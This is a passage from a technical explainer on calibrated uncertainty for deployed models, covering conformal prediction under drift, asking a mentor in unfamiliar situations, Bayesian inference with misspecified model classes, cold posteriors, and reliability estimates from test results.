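where dᵢ is the distance between the distributions of held-out example i and the new example. In the standard method, each vᵢ is 1/(n + 1). With 99 held-out examples, all at a distance of 0.05, a 90% target guarantees at least 80.1%. If the distance is 0.5, the bound falls below zero and guarantees nothing.

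If the data drift gradually, recent examples should count for more. One can give an example that is j steps old the weight ρʲ, with ρ below 1, and replace the kth smallest error with a weighted quantile of the errors. The new example gets weight 1, and its unknown error is treated as infinite. The table assumes 999 held-out examples, a 90% target, and a distribution that moves by 0.001 at each step.

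| ρ | Largest possible loss of coverage | Weight on the infinite error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (standard method) | 99.9 points | 0.1% |
| 0.98 | 9.8 points | 2% |
| 0.95 | 3.8 points | 5% |

Lowering ρ protects coverage by basing the intervals on fewer examples, which tends to widen them. At ρ = 0.9, the infinite error has more than 10% of the weight, so the 90% interval is infinite.

On Australian electricity data, the standard method's coverage fell far below 90% over a long stretch, while the weighted method's stayed close to it. Barber and colleagues also prove a tighter bound that depends only on changes in the errors, so drift in features the model ignores doesn't weaken the guarantee. But someone has to choose the weights in advance, and in practice nobody knows the distances between distributions that the bound depends on. The bound also doesn't show whether drift will lower coverage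 or raise it, and coverage rises if the outcomes become less variable.

### Correcting the intervals as outcomes arrive

Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, replace the assumption about the data with feedback. Let α be the miss rate we want, and αₜ the setting used to build the interval at step t, with smaller values giving wider intervals. After each outcome,

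αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − errₜ),

where errₜ is 1 for a miss and 0 otherwise. With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.005, the step size that Gibbs and Candès used, each miss lowers the setting by 0.0045 and each success raises it by 0.0005. Nine successes therefore cancel one miss.

This rule achieves the right long-run miss rate on any sequence of data. If αₜ falls below 0, the interval becomes infinite and can't miss, so αₜ rises again. If αₜ goes above 1, the interval is empty and always misses, so αₜ falls. αₜ therefore never strays more than γ outside the range from 0 to 1. Over T steps, αₜ changes by γ times the sum of (α − errₜ). Because that change is bounded, the average of errₜ must approach α. Starting from α₁ = 0.1, the gap between them is at most 181/T. After 1,000 predictions, the guarantee still allows a miss rate of 28%, and it takes about 18,100 predictions to guarantee a gap of at most one percentage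 point.

In practice the method usually adapts faster than this. Gibbs and Candès used it to forecast daily swings in share prices. During the 2008 financial crisis, intervals with a fixed setting failed badly for shares in Fannie Mae, the American mortgage company, while the adaptive method's coverage over two-year windows stayed close to 90%.

The long-run coverage guarantee holds even if adversaries such as spammers or enemy armies react to every forecast, but it is only an average over time. A method can have exactly 90% coverage with useless intervals if it gives an infinite interval nine times out of ten and an empty set the tenth time. The misses can also fall on the days that matter most. *Online conformal inference with retrospective adjustment for faster adaptation to distribution shift* (2025) presents a method that rebuilds past predictions as new data arrive. Its update depends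 only on the record of hits and misses, so it keeps the same guarantee, but for the same reason the guarantee is no evidence that the underlying predictions are good.

Later work addresses some of these weaknesses. *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022) presents a method that keeps coverage close to the target over shorter periods. *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage* (2026) notes that if the step size shrinks at a suitable rate, long-run coverage still holds and the threshold settles at the right value when the data are i.i.d. All of these methods need to see the outcomes, so after an agent deletes the wrong database, they can widen its next interval but can't undo the deletion.

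### Asking for help when a situation is unfamiliar

Plaut's research agenda, *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution*, argues that distribution shift is inevitable and that no amount of training can remove the resulting ambiguity. For example, a robot might learn to make coffee on a worktop that is always clear, and then find a vase there. Its training doesn't determine whether breaking the vase is good, bad or neutral. Plaut proposes that agents recognise such situations, ask a person, and act cautiously until they get an answer.

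An agent can't rely on trial and error when a mistake is permanent. Plaut gives the example of an agent with two actions, one of which leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. On its own, the agent can learn which is which only by trying one, and it may then be stuck with low reward. A mentor who demonstrates the right action solves this problem, but the agent still has to know when to ask.

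*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) replaces the i.i.d. assumption with "local generalization", the assumption that lessons from one state carry over to similar ones, which the earlier work on avoiding catastrophe also used. Under this assumption and some standard limits on the complexity of what the agent has to learn, the paper proves that even when actions can have permanent effects, both the number of questions the agent asks and the total reward it loses relative to the mentor grow more slowly than time. An agent that asked 100 questions in its first 10,000 steps and 1,000 in its first million would fit this pattern, since its rate of asking falls from 1% to 0.1%.

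Local generalization, like the known gap in Garov and Chaudhuri's positive result, treats unfamiliarity as a matter of distance, and the right distance is hard to find. In Plaut's example, a 3 mm spot and a 3.1 mm spot on an X-ray look almost identical, but if the risk of cancer jumps at 3 mm, a sensible measure has to place them far apart. The proof also requires the agent to compute these distances perfectly, which Plaut calls unrealistic. A version without a mentor, in which the agent can only act or abstain, goes back to assuming that states are i.i.d.

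An experiment in the video game CoinRun shows how hard it can be to recognise an unfamiliar situation. An agent learned to collect a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level, and succeeded about 95% of the time. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent ran past it to the right-hand wall. They then let the agent hand control to a mentor and compared several rules for when it should do so.

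An ensemble and another established detection method did no better than choosing levels at random and asking at the start. Asking when the agent's highest action probability was low worked better, and so did asking at random moments during play. Random moments probably worked because an agent that is still playing after a long time has usually missed the coin. Asking at random moments would help little if reaching the wrong goal did immediate harm. The ensemble's failure resembles the tank problem. Its networks all trained with the coin at the right-hand end, so nothing in their training would make them disagree about running right.

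Plaut also reports a test on language-model agents, which could quit a task instead of asking. Researchers gave 12 models 144 simulated tasks involving tools, and another language model scored their safety and helpfulness from 0 to 3. Detailed instructions on when to quit raised the average safety score by 0.40 and lowered helpfulness by 0.03. The experiment had no comparison prompt that urged caution without mentioning quitting, so the safety gain may have come from the warning rather than the option to quit.

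## What happens when the true process lies outside the model class?

Even with i.i.d. data, Bayesian inference can go badly wrong if none of the hypotheses is right. Suppose an AI model succeeds on 80% of its uses, independently each time, but the prior allows only two success rates, 70% and 95%. After 80 successes in 100 uses, the data favour the 70% rate by about 90,000 to 1. Almost all the posterior probability is now on a false hypothesis, and more results will only increase it.

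### The closest member of the class

The posterior settles on 70% because that rate is closer to the truth in relative entropy, also called Kullback–Leibler divergence. For a true distribution P* and a hypothesis P_θ,

D(P*‖P_θ) = average of log( P*(y) / P_θ(y) ), with y drawn from P*.

This is zero only if the two distributions match. Here it is 0.026 for the 70% rate and 0.140 for the 95% rate. Each use adds the difference, 0.114 on average, to the log odds in favor of the 70% rate. A hundred uses add 11.4 on average, which multiplies the odds by e^11.4, or about 90,000.

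Robert Berk proved an early version of the general result in 1966, showing that as data accumulate, the posterior concentrates around the member of the class closest to the truth in relative entropy. *Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics* (Kleijn and van der Vaart, 2006) extended the result to infinite-dimensional classes and showed how fast the posterior concentrates. The result holds only under certain conditions, and *On Posterior Concentration in Misspecified Models* (Ramamoorthi, Sriram and Martin, 2013) gives examples in which putting some prior weight near the closest member isn't enough.

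In 2012 Kleijn and van der Vaart also worked out the posterior's width. Jewson (2026), in *Bayesian inference under model misspecification*, reviews this result. Let V be the average curvature of the negative log-likelihood at the closest member, and let J be the covariance of the log-likelihood's gradient from one case to the next. With n cases,

posterior covariance ≈ V⁻¹/n

covariance of the fitted parameters ≈ V⁻¹JV⁻¹/n.

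The second formula, called the sandwich covariance, describes how much the best-fitting parameters would vary if the dataset were collected again. The posterior covariance depends on how sharply the likelihood falls away from its peak, which reliably indicates that variation only if the assumed noise is right. The two formulas agree in a well-specified class, where J equals V, but can differ by any amount in a misspecified one. *A comparison of learning rate selection methods in generalized Bayesian inference* (2020) warns that a 95% posterior interval can then have coverage arbitrarily far from 95%. Brunel (2026), in *Bernstein-von Mises theorem for log-concave posteriors*, proves a version of the Gaussian limit that needs no technical smoothness assumptions when the log-likelihood is concave, as it is in logistic regression.

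### A line fitted to a parabola

Suppose the true process is y = x² plus Gaussian noise with standard deviation 0.1. We draw 10,000 values of x uniformly between 0 and 1 and fit a straight line, using the correct noise level and an almost flat prior. The closest line is y = x − 1/6. It stays within 0.17 of the true curve between 0 and 1, but at x = 2 it gives 1.83 when the true value is 4.

| | x = 0.5 | x = 2 |
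|---|---|---|
| True value | 0.25 | 4 |
| Closest line | 0.33 | 1.83 |
| Error | 0.08 | 2.17 |
| Posterior standard deviation | 0.0010 | 0.0053 |
| Sandwich standard deviation | 0.0012 | 0.0072 |

At x = 2 the error is about 400 posterior standard deviations. With a million points the posterior standard deviation would fall to 0.0005, but the error would still be 2.17.

The sandwich estimate is somewhat wider than the posterior because the points scatter around the line by more than the noise alone. A 95% posterior interval at x = 2 therefore contains the closest line's value in only about 85% of datasets. But the sandwich estimate measures only how much the fitted line would move with new data, so it also understates the actual error by a factor of about 300. An ensemble would have the same problem, because nearly all of a hundred lines fitted to a hundred fresh datasets would fall within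 a few hundredths of each other at x = 2.

Epistemic uncertainty in a Bayesian calculation therefore doesn't include doubt about whether the model class contains the true process. Here, 10,000 points are enough to identify the best line, so almost no epistemic uncertainty remains, and the posterior gives no probability to the possibility that the truth isn't a line.

The closest member also depends on where the inputs fall, because relative entropy is an average over them. If x ran from 0 to 2, the closest line would be y = 2x − 2/3, with an error at x = 2 of only 0.67. When the model is wrong, the posterior favors the member that fits the training inputs best overall, which may fit the inputs in use poorly. Covariate shift can therefore harm a Bayesian with the wrong model, although it is harmless in principle to one with the right model.

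### Weakening the likelihood

One repair is to raise the likelihood to a power η, called the learning rate, before applying Bayes' rule. The same method corrected for duplicated data in the earlier example with five copies. An η below 1 gives the data less weight and multiplies the posterior covariance by about 1/η.

In the line example, matching the sandwich requires η = 0.64 at x = 0.5 and η = 0.54 at x = 2. Jewson notes that a single learning rate generally can't match the sandwich for every parameter, and describes methods that adjust the curvature of the likelihood instead. Neither approach is designed to cover the error of 2.17. To make the posterior standard deviation that large, we would have to count all 10,000 points together as less than a tenth of one point.

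Weakening the likelihood can also improve the predictions themselves. *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* (Grünwald and van Ommen, 2014; shorter journal version, 2017) gives an example in which ordinary Bayesian inference does badly even though the model class contains the right curve. Each data point depends on a fair coin toss. On heads, x is uniform between −1 and 1, and y is noise around zero. On tails, x and y are both exactly zero. The right curve is y = 0, and the class contains all polynomials up to degree 50. The only mistake is the standard assumption that the noise is equally strong at every x.

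With 100 points, the posterior average was a wavy curve that followed the noise, even though the points at (0, 0) lie exactly on the right curve. A single flat curve uses one noise level everywhere, which is too high at zero and too low elsewhere. A mixture of many wavy curves that all pass close to (0, 0) predicts a narrow spread there and a wide one elsewhere, which matches the true noise better. The mixture therefore gets a better log score than the best single curve, and Bayes' rule gives more weight to the complicated polynomials in it, even though their average predicts y worse.

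In the main experiment, the model class had 50 or 100 candidate variables, of which four mattered. Standard Bayes chose too many variables, and its squared errors were larger than it predicted. It eventually recovered, but needed more data with 100 variables than with 50. When the noise assumption was correct, the extra variables did no harm.

Their remedy, SafeBayes, chooses η from the data. For each value of η, it predicts each case from the earlier ones and adds up the losses. It averages the log losses of the individual hypotheses instead of taking the log loss of their average prediction. Suppose two equally weighted hypotheses gave the observed outcome probabilities of 90% and 10%. Their average prediction is 50%, with a log loss of 0.69, but their average log loss is 1.20. SafeBayes uses the average log loss, so it penalises a posterior that scores well only by mixing hypotheses that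 disagree.

SafeBayes chose an η of about 0.4 in the polynomial example and predicted well. In the main experiment it needed about twice as much data as in the correctly specified version, as one would expect when half the points carry almost no information. Treating η as another unknown and inferring it by Bayes' rule failed because this again favors the mixture. Grünwald and van Ommen call their example "evilly chosen" and leave open how often real data behave this way.

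Other ways of choosing η can go wrong. Ray, Avella Medina and Rush simulated a regression with an important variable missing (*Statistical Guarantees for Data-driven Posterior Tempering*, 2026). With SafeBayes, η stayed roughly constant as the sample grew. When η was chosen by cross-validation on the log score, it shrank roughly as 1/n, so 5,000 data points carried about as much total weight as 100.

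With plenty of data, the choice of η may hardly affect predictions. *Predictive performance of power posteriors* (McLatchie, Fong and colleagues, 2024) proved that when the posterior concentrates, any η in a fixed positive range gives nearly the same posterior predictive distribution. In the line example, halving η raises the standard deviation for a new observation at x = 2 only from 0.1001 to 0.1003, because almost all of it comes from noise. McLatchie and colleagues conclude that tempering the likelihood can't correct miscalibration caused by misspecification, because the closest member of the model class is miscalibrated too.

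### Cold posteriors

The opposite adjustment often helps in neural networks. In *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?*, Wenzel, Roth and colleagues (2020) raised the whole posterior, including the prior, to the power 1/T. A temperature T below 1 gives a sharper, "cold" posterior, as if every training example appeared 1/T times.

On CIFAR-10 photographs, temperatures below 0.1 clearly improved accuracy, log score and calibration. Even T = 0.0001, which counts each photograph 10,000 times, did better than T = 1. On film reviews, the best temperatures were between about 0.01 and 0.2. At T = 1, the Bayesian average did worse than a single network trained in the ordinary way.

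This is odd, because counting every example many times makes a posterior overconfident. Wenzel and colleagues checked whether their sampling method was the cause. T = 1 worked best on synthetic data generated from the prior, where the model class was correct by construction. This suggested that the prior or likelihood didn't suit the real data.

One explanation for the cold posterior effect is how people select benchmark images. *A statistical theory of cold posteriors in deep neural networks* (Aitchison, 2020) notes that such datasets tend to keep only images on which several labellers agreed. Suppose one hypothesis gives "cat" a probability of 90% and another gives it 60%. A single "cat" label favours the first by 1.5 to 1, but three independent "cat" labels favour it by 1.5³, or about 3.4 to 1. A model given only one label per image therefore puts too little weight on that label, and cooling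 the posterior restores some of the weight. As the theory predicts, the effect disappeared and eventually reversed when Aitchison added noise to the labels. *Cold Posteriors and Aleatoric Uncertainty* (Adlam, Snoek and Smith, 2020) makes the related argument that common priors assume far more label noise than these datasets contain.

Another explanation for the cold posterior effect is data augmentation, in which engineers train on flipped, shifted or otherwise altered copies of each image. The usual software then no longer computes a proper likelihood. *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* (Izmailov and colleagues, 2021) found that cold posteriors were unnecessary and sometimes harmful, and that the effect came largely from augmentation. *On Uncertainty, Tempering, and Data Augmentation in Bayesian Classification* (2022) reports that removing augmentation nearly removes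 the effect, including in all of Wenzel and colleagues' examples.

But an improper likelihood can't fully explain the cold posterior effect. Nabarro, Fortuin and colleagues (2021), in *Data augmentation in Bayesian neural networks and the cold posterior effect*, built models that handle augmentation with a valid likelihood, and the effect persisted. *Disentangling the Roles of Curation, Data-Augmentation and the Prior* (2021) reproduced the effect with curation alone, with data augmentation alone, and with the prior alone.

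The effect also occurs outside image classification. *Priors Matter* (van der Vaart, Yorke-Smith and Spaan, 2025) found it, without data augmentation, in agents that learn to play simple video games by estimating the value of each action. Lower temperatures improved play, although one would expect an agent that underestimates its uncertainty to explore too little. The trained weights had heavier tails than the usual Gaussian prior, and a Laplace prior, which has heavier tails, fitted them better and improved performance. The errors in the value estimates weren't Gaussian either, so the Gaussian likelihood was also wrong.

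According to *On Cold Posteriors of Probabilistic Neural Networks* (2024), misspecification produces the effect only if the ordinary posterior underfits, meaning that it fits the data less closely than it should. This condition covers several of these causes and also explains why the effect is the reverse of what Grünwald and van Ommen found. Their model class underestimated the noise at most inputs and gave the data too much weight, whereas a class that assumes noisy labels when the labels are clean will give them too little.

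Work from 2026 adds a cause unrelated to the true process. Mean-field variational inference, which treats the weights as independent, distorts the posterior, and cooling can partly undo the distortion. *Gaussian Mean Field Variational Inference can Overestimate Predictive Variance* (2026) shows that in linear regression a suitable cold temperature can make the approximation's predictions match those of the exact posterior. In *The Impact of Likelihood Tempering on the Limiting Predictive Moments*, Zhang and Randrianarisoa (2026) studied very wide linear networks in which only the likelihood is sharpened. They found that lowering the temperature as a power of the width could recover the exact posterior's mean or its variance, but never both.

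Researchers therefore argue less now about whether Bayesian averaging works in deep networks. Without data augmentation, the ordinary posterior often does well on images. But a temperature below 1 can compensate for at least four different faults, so an engineer who finds that lowering the temperature helps still doesn't know which assumption was wrong. A temperature tuned on familiar data may also be wrong for unfamiliar inputs, where different assumptions matter.

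### Larger classes and model checks

The obvious response to misspecification is to use a larger model class. In the parabola example, we could allow higher powers of x. With the same 10,000 points and an almost flat prior, the posterior at x = 2 changes as follows.

| Highest power of x | Error of the closest member | Posterior standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.17 | 0.005 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.03 |
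| 3 | 0 | 0.17 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.98 |
| 5 | 0 | 5.7 |

Every class from the second row on contains the truth, but the error bars grow about sixfold with each extra power. When the class includes fifth powers, the data between 0 and 1 hardly constrain the value at x = 2. Those wide error bars are right for someone who has no idea which powers matter. To get narrower ones, we need a prior that favours simple curves, and the answer then depends on that prior.

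A larger class still has to contain the true process. If the real curve flattened out at x = 1.5, every polynomial in the table would be wrong at x = 2, and the quadratic would give its wrong prediction with high confidence. Enlarging one part of the class can also make the results worse if another part stays wrong, as adding variables did in Grünwald and van Ommen's experiment.

Another reply is to check the fitted model against the data. If the line were right, the squared residuals would average 0.0100, give or take 0.0001. They average 0.0156, so the line clearly fails. This check works only if the misspecification shows up in the available data. If the true curve were straight up to x = 1 and bent afterwards, the line would pass every check on these 10,000 points. The light-only tank classifier also passes, because brightness explains every label in the archive.

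A failed check also doesn't show how large the errors will be elsewhere. For that, an analyst can run what Jewson calls a sensitivity analysis, which checks how the conclusion changes under other plausible models. At x = 2, the line gives 1.83 and the quadratic gives about 4.00, so anyone who fits both can see that the line's error bar of 0.005 can't be trusted there. This only works if the analyst thinks to try the quadratic. Jewson also cautions that even some very complex models may be misspecified.

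### Posteriors aimed at prediction

Some statisticians keep the misspecified class and change what the posterior is for. Jewson explains that the ordinary posterior is the distribution q over hypotheses that minimises

average over q of −log P(data | θ) + D(q‖prior).

The first term rewards fit, and the second rewards staying close to the prior. Because the first term scores each hypothesis separately, the posterior in the opening example ended up with almost no weight on the 95% rate. An alternative is to score the average prediction. A mixture with 60% of its weight on the 70% rate and 40% on the 95% rate predicts 0.6 × 0.70 + 0.4 × 0.95 = 80%, which is the true rate. With enough data, a posterior chosen by this score would keep both hypotheses, with weights approaching those in the mixture.

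This assumes that future cases resemble past ones and that some mixture of the hypotheses predicts well. Neither assumption holds for the parabola at x = 2, because the mean of any mixture of lines is another line, and training selects only for mixtures that predict well between 0 and 1.

One can also replace the log-likelihood with a different loss. Under a Gaussian likelihood, an observation ten standard deviations from its prediction adds 50 to the loss, while a typical one adds 0.5, so a single faulty rating can outweigh dozens of good ones. Jewson describes losses that limit this influence. With these losses, the posterior concentrates on a different member of the class, and someone has to decide which kinds of error matter. The scale of the loss is also arbitrary. Doubling the loss leaves the best member unchanged but roughly halves the posterior variance, so the error bars need separate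 calibration.

### A set of probabilities in place of one

Imprecise probability replaces a single distribution with a set of them. For the sunny American tank, a prior of 90% on the brightness rule gives the label "American" a probability of 14%, while a prior of 10% gives it 86%. Someone with no good reason to choose between these priors can keep every prior from 10% to 90% and report a range of 14% to 86%.

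Bayes' rule then updates every prior in the set. If a person labels the photograph "American", the range for the next one like it narrows to between 66% and 94%. If the set had included priors of 0% and 100%, no label could have narrowed the range, so learning requires excluding some priors from the set.

A common decision rule, which Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler derived from axioms in 1989, is to judge each action by its worst expected outcome over the set. In the earlier example, a system following this rule would act without asking only if the lowest probability of success was above 96%. A wide set makes the rule cautious, sometimes so cautious that the system is of little use.

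Using a set of probabilities still requires a good model class. Only one member of the set needs to be close to the truth, but if the set contained only brightness rules, every member would still give the wrong label a high probability. A set of straight lines would do no better at x = 2.

Infra-Bayesianism, a theory that Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel began publishing in 2020, goes further by making each hypothesis a set of probability distributions, so that a hypothesis can describe part of the world and leave the rest open. For the parabola, one hypothesis might be "the slope is between 0 and 5 everywhere up to x = 2". This is true, although it doesn't specify a particular curve. Since the data put the value at x = 1 close to 1, the hypothesis implies that the value at x = 2 is between about 1 and 6.

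The agent has a prior over these partial hypotheses and chooses actions by their worst expected outcome under each one. If some hypothesis is true and the agent can learn it without irreversible mistakes, the aim is to prove that the agent does about as well as that hypothesis guarantees. The class must therefore contain a true partial description, which is a much weaker requirement than containing a complete one. But the guarantee may also be weak. A hypothesis that leaves photographs of American tanks in sunshine unconstrained is easy to get right, but its worst case for such a photograph is an error. The work is mostly theoretical and doesn't yet offer a practical way to calibrate a large network.

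### Asking when no hypothesis is right

If the right hypothesis is missing from a KWIK learner's class, the remaining hypotheses can all give the same wrong answer, or the learner can eliminate every hypothesis. Taylor and colleagues suggest that an ideal learner would detect patterns that none of its hypotheses can model well, and decline to answer in those cases.

István Szita and Csaba Szepesvári partly addressed this problem in 2011 with agnostic KWIK learning, which allows the truth to lie outside the class as long as some member comes close to it. The further the closest member is from the truth, the more error the learner is allowed. The learner also has to ask many more questions. Taylor and colleagues report that even for linear functions, the number may be exponential in the number of features. If it doubled with each feature, 20 features would require about a million questions,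 compared with 20 when the function is exactly linear and there is no noise.

In the earlier example with three features, the learner subtracted one known value from another to work out a third. If the function is only within 0.1 of a linear one, each of the three values can be off by 0.1, so the calculated value can be off by 0.3. Longer calculations can add up more errors, so the learner can safely work out fewer answers from the ones it knows.

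Jessica Taylor proposed a different relaxation in the talk that MIRI published. Suppose the system's prior over labelling rules is Q, but nature draws the true rule f from an unknown distribution P. The "grain of truth" condition is

Q(f) ≥ P(f)/k for every f.

With k = 1,000, the system's prior may underrate any rule, but by no more than a factor of 1,000.

The condition limits how much the wrong prior can increase log loss. Q gives any sequence of labels at least 1/k of the probability that P gives it, so Q's total log loss over the sequence exceeds P's by at most log k. For k = 1,000 this is 6.9, however long the sequence. By a standard inequality, the squared differences between the two forecasts add up to at most 3.45 on average, so Q's forecast differs from P's by more than ten percentage points on at most 345 inputs on average, even over millions of uses. These bounds require no i.i.d.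 assumption, but the system must receive the right label after each forecast.

Any one of those 345 forecasts could still lead to a catastrophe. The condition helps here too, because before any data arrive, an event with probability q under Q has probability at most kq under P. With k = 1,000, the system can keep the risk under P below one in a thousand by going ahead only if the risk under Q is below one in a million. Taylor's initial results suggested that a system can do well and avoid catastrophes in at least some settings, such as learning labels one at a time, but the work was unfinished.

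The grain of truth assumption can hold when a prior's weights are bad, but not when the true hypothesis is missing. If the true process is a parabola, a prior that contains only straight lines gives it zero probability, so no finite k satisfies the condition. In practice nobody knows k either, and a cautious guess makes the system ask far more often.

### Choosing data with the wrong class

Misspecification does more damage when the learner chooses its own training data, because the wrong model class then affects both which points it chooses and how it fits them. For a straight line, the usual rule of choosing the most informative inputs picks the two ends of the range. If the true process is the parabola y = x² and we take half our points at x = 0 and half at x = 1, we get the line y = x. Its mean squared error between 0 and 1 is 1/30, six times the 1/180 of the closest line, which we would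 have approximately found by fitting many points chosen uniformly at random.

Tang, Sloman and Kaski (2026), in *Representative, Informative, and De-Amplifying*, split the error of a fitted model into three parts:

- the error of the closest member of the class, which no choice of data can reduce
- the distance between the fitted model and that closest member
- an interaction, which is positive when these two errors tend to point the same way and negative when they offset each other.

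For y = x, the first part is 1/180, the second is 1/36, and the interaction is zero.

They also prove an upper bound on the error that is proportional to the largest ratio between how often an input occurs in use and how often it occurs in training. Under-sampling a common kind of input therefore magnifies the effect of a wrong model class. Their selection rule, R-IDeA, selects informative inputs that also keep the training set similar to the inputs in use. It also gives priority to inputs where a new label should pull the fitted model towards the closest member of the class. The closest member isn't known in advance, so they train a second model that fits the existing data but whose predictions differ from the first model's, and give priority to inputs where the two sets of predictions are far apart.

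Tang and colleagues tested the rule on fitting a line to a quadratic, locating sound sources, and choosing when to take blood samples after a drug dose. With misspecified models, it had the lowest error in all three tests, ahead of random selection and the usual rule. In the last two, the training inputs it chose were the least similar to the test inputs, so similarity alone doesn't explain its success. Using the method requires knowing which inputs will occur in use and tuning its settings. It also doesn't improve the model class, so even ideal data can only lead a learner that fits lines to the line closest to the quadratic.

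## How much can test results say about a deployed model's failure rate?

Someone who only needs to know how often a model will fail over a year can estimate a single number, the failure rate q, without predicting which inputs it will fail on. If the test inputs are drawn independently from the inputs the model receives in use, misspecification is no longer a concern, because the hypotheses cover every rate from 0 to 1.

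### Counting failures

Suppose the model fails k of n tests. The likelihood of a rate q is then proportional to q^k (1 − q)^(n − k). A convenient prior is the Beta distribution, whose density is proportional to q^(a − 1) (1 − q)^(b − 1) for two positive numbers a and b. Multiplying the prior by the likelihood gives

q^(a + k − 1) (1 − q)^(b + n − k − 1),

which is another Beta distribution, with a + k in place of a and b + n − k in place of b. The prior therefore counts like a failures and b successes seen before the tests began. The posterior mean, which is also the probability that the next use fails, is (a + k)/(a + b + n).

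Setting a = b = 1 in the Beta prior makes every failure rate equally likely before testing. If the model then passes all 3,000 tests, the probability that its failure rate is above u is (1 − u)^3001. This probability falls to 5% at u = 0.0998%, so the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 0.1%. The probability that the next use fails is 1/3,002, and the expected number of failures in a million uses is about 333.

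The actual number of failures could be far from 333, because all the uses share one unknown failure rate. There is roughly a 5% chance of fewer than 17 failures and a 5% chance of more than 1,000. The probability that the next m uses all succeed is 3,001/(3,001 + m), which is 97% for a hundred uses, 50% for 3,001 and 0.3% for a million. Treating the rate as known to be exactly 1/3,002 would make the probability for a million uses around 10^−145.

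*The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) explains that classical statistics gives almost the same bound but with a different meaning. If the failure rate were above 0.1%, the model would have less than a 5% chance of passing all 3,000 tests. That statement needs no prior, but it doesn't give the probability that the rate is below 0.1%.

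Both versions assume that the grader catches every failure. If it catches only half of them, the upper bound doubles to 0.2%. If the developer finds failures, fixes them and runs the same 3,000 prompts again, a second run with no failures doesn't count as 3,000 fresh draws.

### When the prior decides the answer

The table gives the expected number of failures in a million uses under three priors. The second, with a = b = ½, is a common alternative to the uniform prior. The third is the uniform prior updated on 9,998 clean tests of the model's previous version, as if they were tests of the new one.

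| Prior | After 0 failures in 3,000 tests | After 300 failures in 3,000 tests |
|---|---|---|
| a = 1, b = 1 | 333 | 100,267 |
| a = ½, b = ½ | 167 | 100,133 |
| a = 1, b = 9,999 | 77 | 23,154 |

The first two priors give almost identical forecasts after 300 failures, but after no failures one forecast is twice the other, and few people could say which of the two priors they hold. The third prior looks attractive when a model has passed every test, but it predicts a failure rate of 2.3% for a model that has just failed 10% of its tests.

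Engineers who assess safety-critical software, such as nuclear plant protection systems, have the same difficulty because good software rarely fails in testing. One answer is conservative Bayesian inference. The assessor states only the beliefs about the failure rate that they are prepared to defend, then uses the most pessimistic prior consistent with those beliefs.

Suppose the assessor is 50% confident, before any tests, that the failure rate is at most 1 in 10,000, and won't commit to anything else. They want to claim that the rate is at most 1 in 1,000. To make clean tests support that claim as little as possible, the worst prior puts the first 50% at exactly 1 in 10,000, the rate in the permitted range that is least likely to produce a clean record. It puts the other 50% just above 1 in 1,000, where the claim is false but a clean record is as likely as possible. If c is the initial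 confidence, the posterior confidence after n clean tests is

c(1 − 0.0001)^n / [c(1 − 0.0001)^n + (1 − c)(1 − 0.001)^n].

For c = 50% and n = 3,000, this is 93.7%, close to the 95% that the uniform prior gives. If the assessor starts with only 10% confidence, the result is 62%. An assessor who starts with no confidence stays at zero however many tests the model passes, because the worst prior then puts all the probability on failure rates just above 1 in 1,000.

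The worst prior also depends on the claim. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako, 2025) works out worst cases for the probability that software will run without failure in future. In the example with 50% initial confidence, suppose the claim is that the next 3,000 uses will all succeed. The worst prior then puts the other 50% of its probability on a failure rate of about 0.04%. Software with that rate could easily pass 3,000 tests and still fail in the next 3,000 uses. The tests would have exposed a much higher rate, and a much lower one would do little harm. Under this prior, the probability that the next 3,000 uses all succeed is 61%.

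This is higher than the 50% that the uniform prior gives for a run of about the same length. The assessor's one commitment, a 50% chance that the rate is at most 1 in 10,000, is much more optimistic than the uniform prior, which gives that range a 0.01% chance. Conservative inference guards against the parts of the prior that the assessor left open, but it can't correct a commitment that was too optimistic.

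### The mix of tasks in use

A model's failure rate depends on how it is used. Software engineers call the probability distribution of inputs in actual operation the operational profile. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models*, show how much this profile can matter, using two older models and two reading tests. BoolQ asks yes-or-no questions about short passages, and RACE-H asks multiple-choice questions at high-school level. GPT-4o answered 91% of BoolQ questions and 55% of RACE-H questions correctly, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered 90% and 84% correctly. Weighting those scores by three different mixes of the two question types gives these failure rates.

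| Share of RACE-H questions in use | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 13% | 11% |
| 52% | 28% | 13% |
| 90% | 41% | 15% |

The two models would fail at nearly the same rate for a buyer whose users mostly ask the first kind of question. If the users mostly ask the second kind, GPT-4o would fail almost three times as often as the other model.

A benchmark's mix of questions reflects which ones its makers could collect and grade. In their overall scores, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues give reading 85% of the weight and coding 15% because the reading datasets were larger. They use these weights to demonstrate their method and warn that weights chosen this way are unsuitable for real deployments. Adding more questions in the same proportions only makes the estimate for the wrong mix more precise.

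Suppose all 3,000 clean tests were in English, but 5% of real use is in a language where the model fails 10% of the time. That use alone produces an overall failure rate of 0.5%, five times the upper bound from the tests, which was correct only for English.

If a developer knows what share of use each group accounts for, they can estimate a failure rate for each group and weight it by that share. Suppose a model passes all 3,000 tests, of which 2,900 are in English and 100 are in another language that accounts for 20% of use. With a separate uniform prior for each language, the expected failure rates are 1/2,902 and 1/102, and the weighted average is 0.22%. That is about 2,200 failures in a million uses, most of them in the second language, compared with 333 when the tests are pooled.

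Developers can estimate a profile from usage logs or surveys of what people do with a model. They also have to keep updating the profile, since new features and users' reactions to the model change how people use it.

### Sharing evidence between related tasks

Success in one of the two languages may be evidence about the other, which a hierarchical model takes into account and separate priors do not. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues propose a hierarchical method called HIP-LLM, which has three levels: subdomains such as basic Python exercises, domains such as coding, and the language model as a whole.

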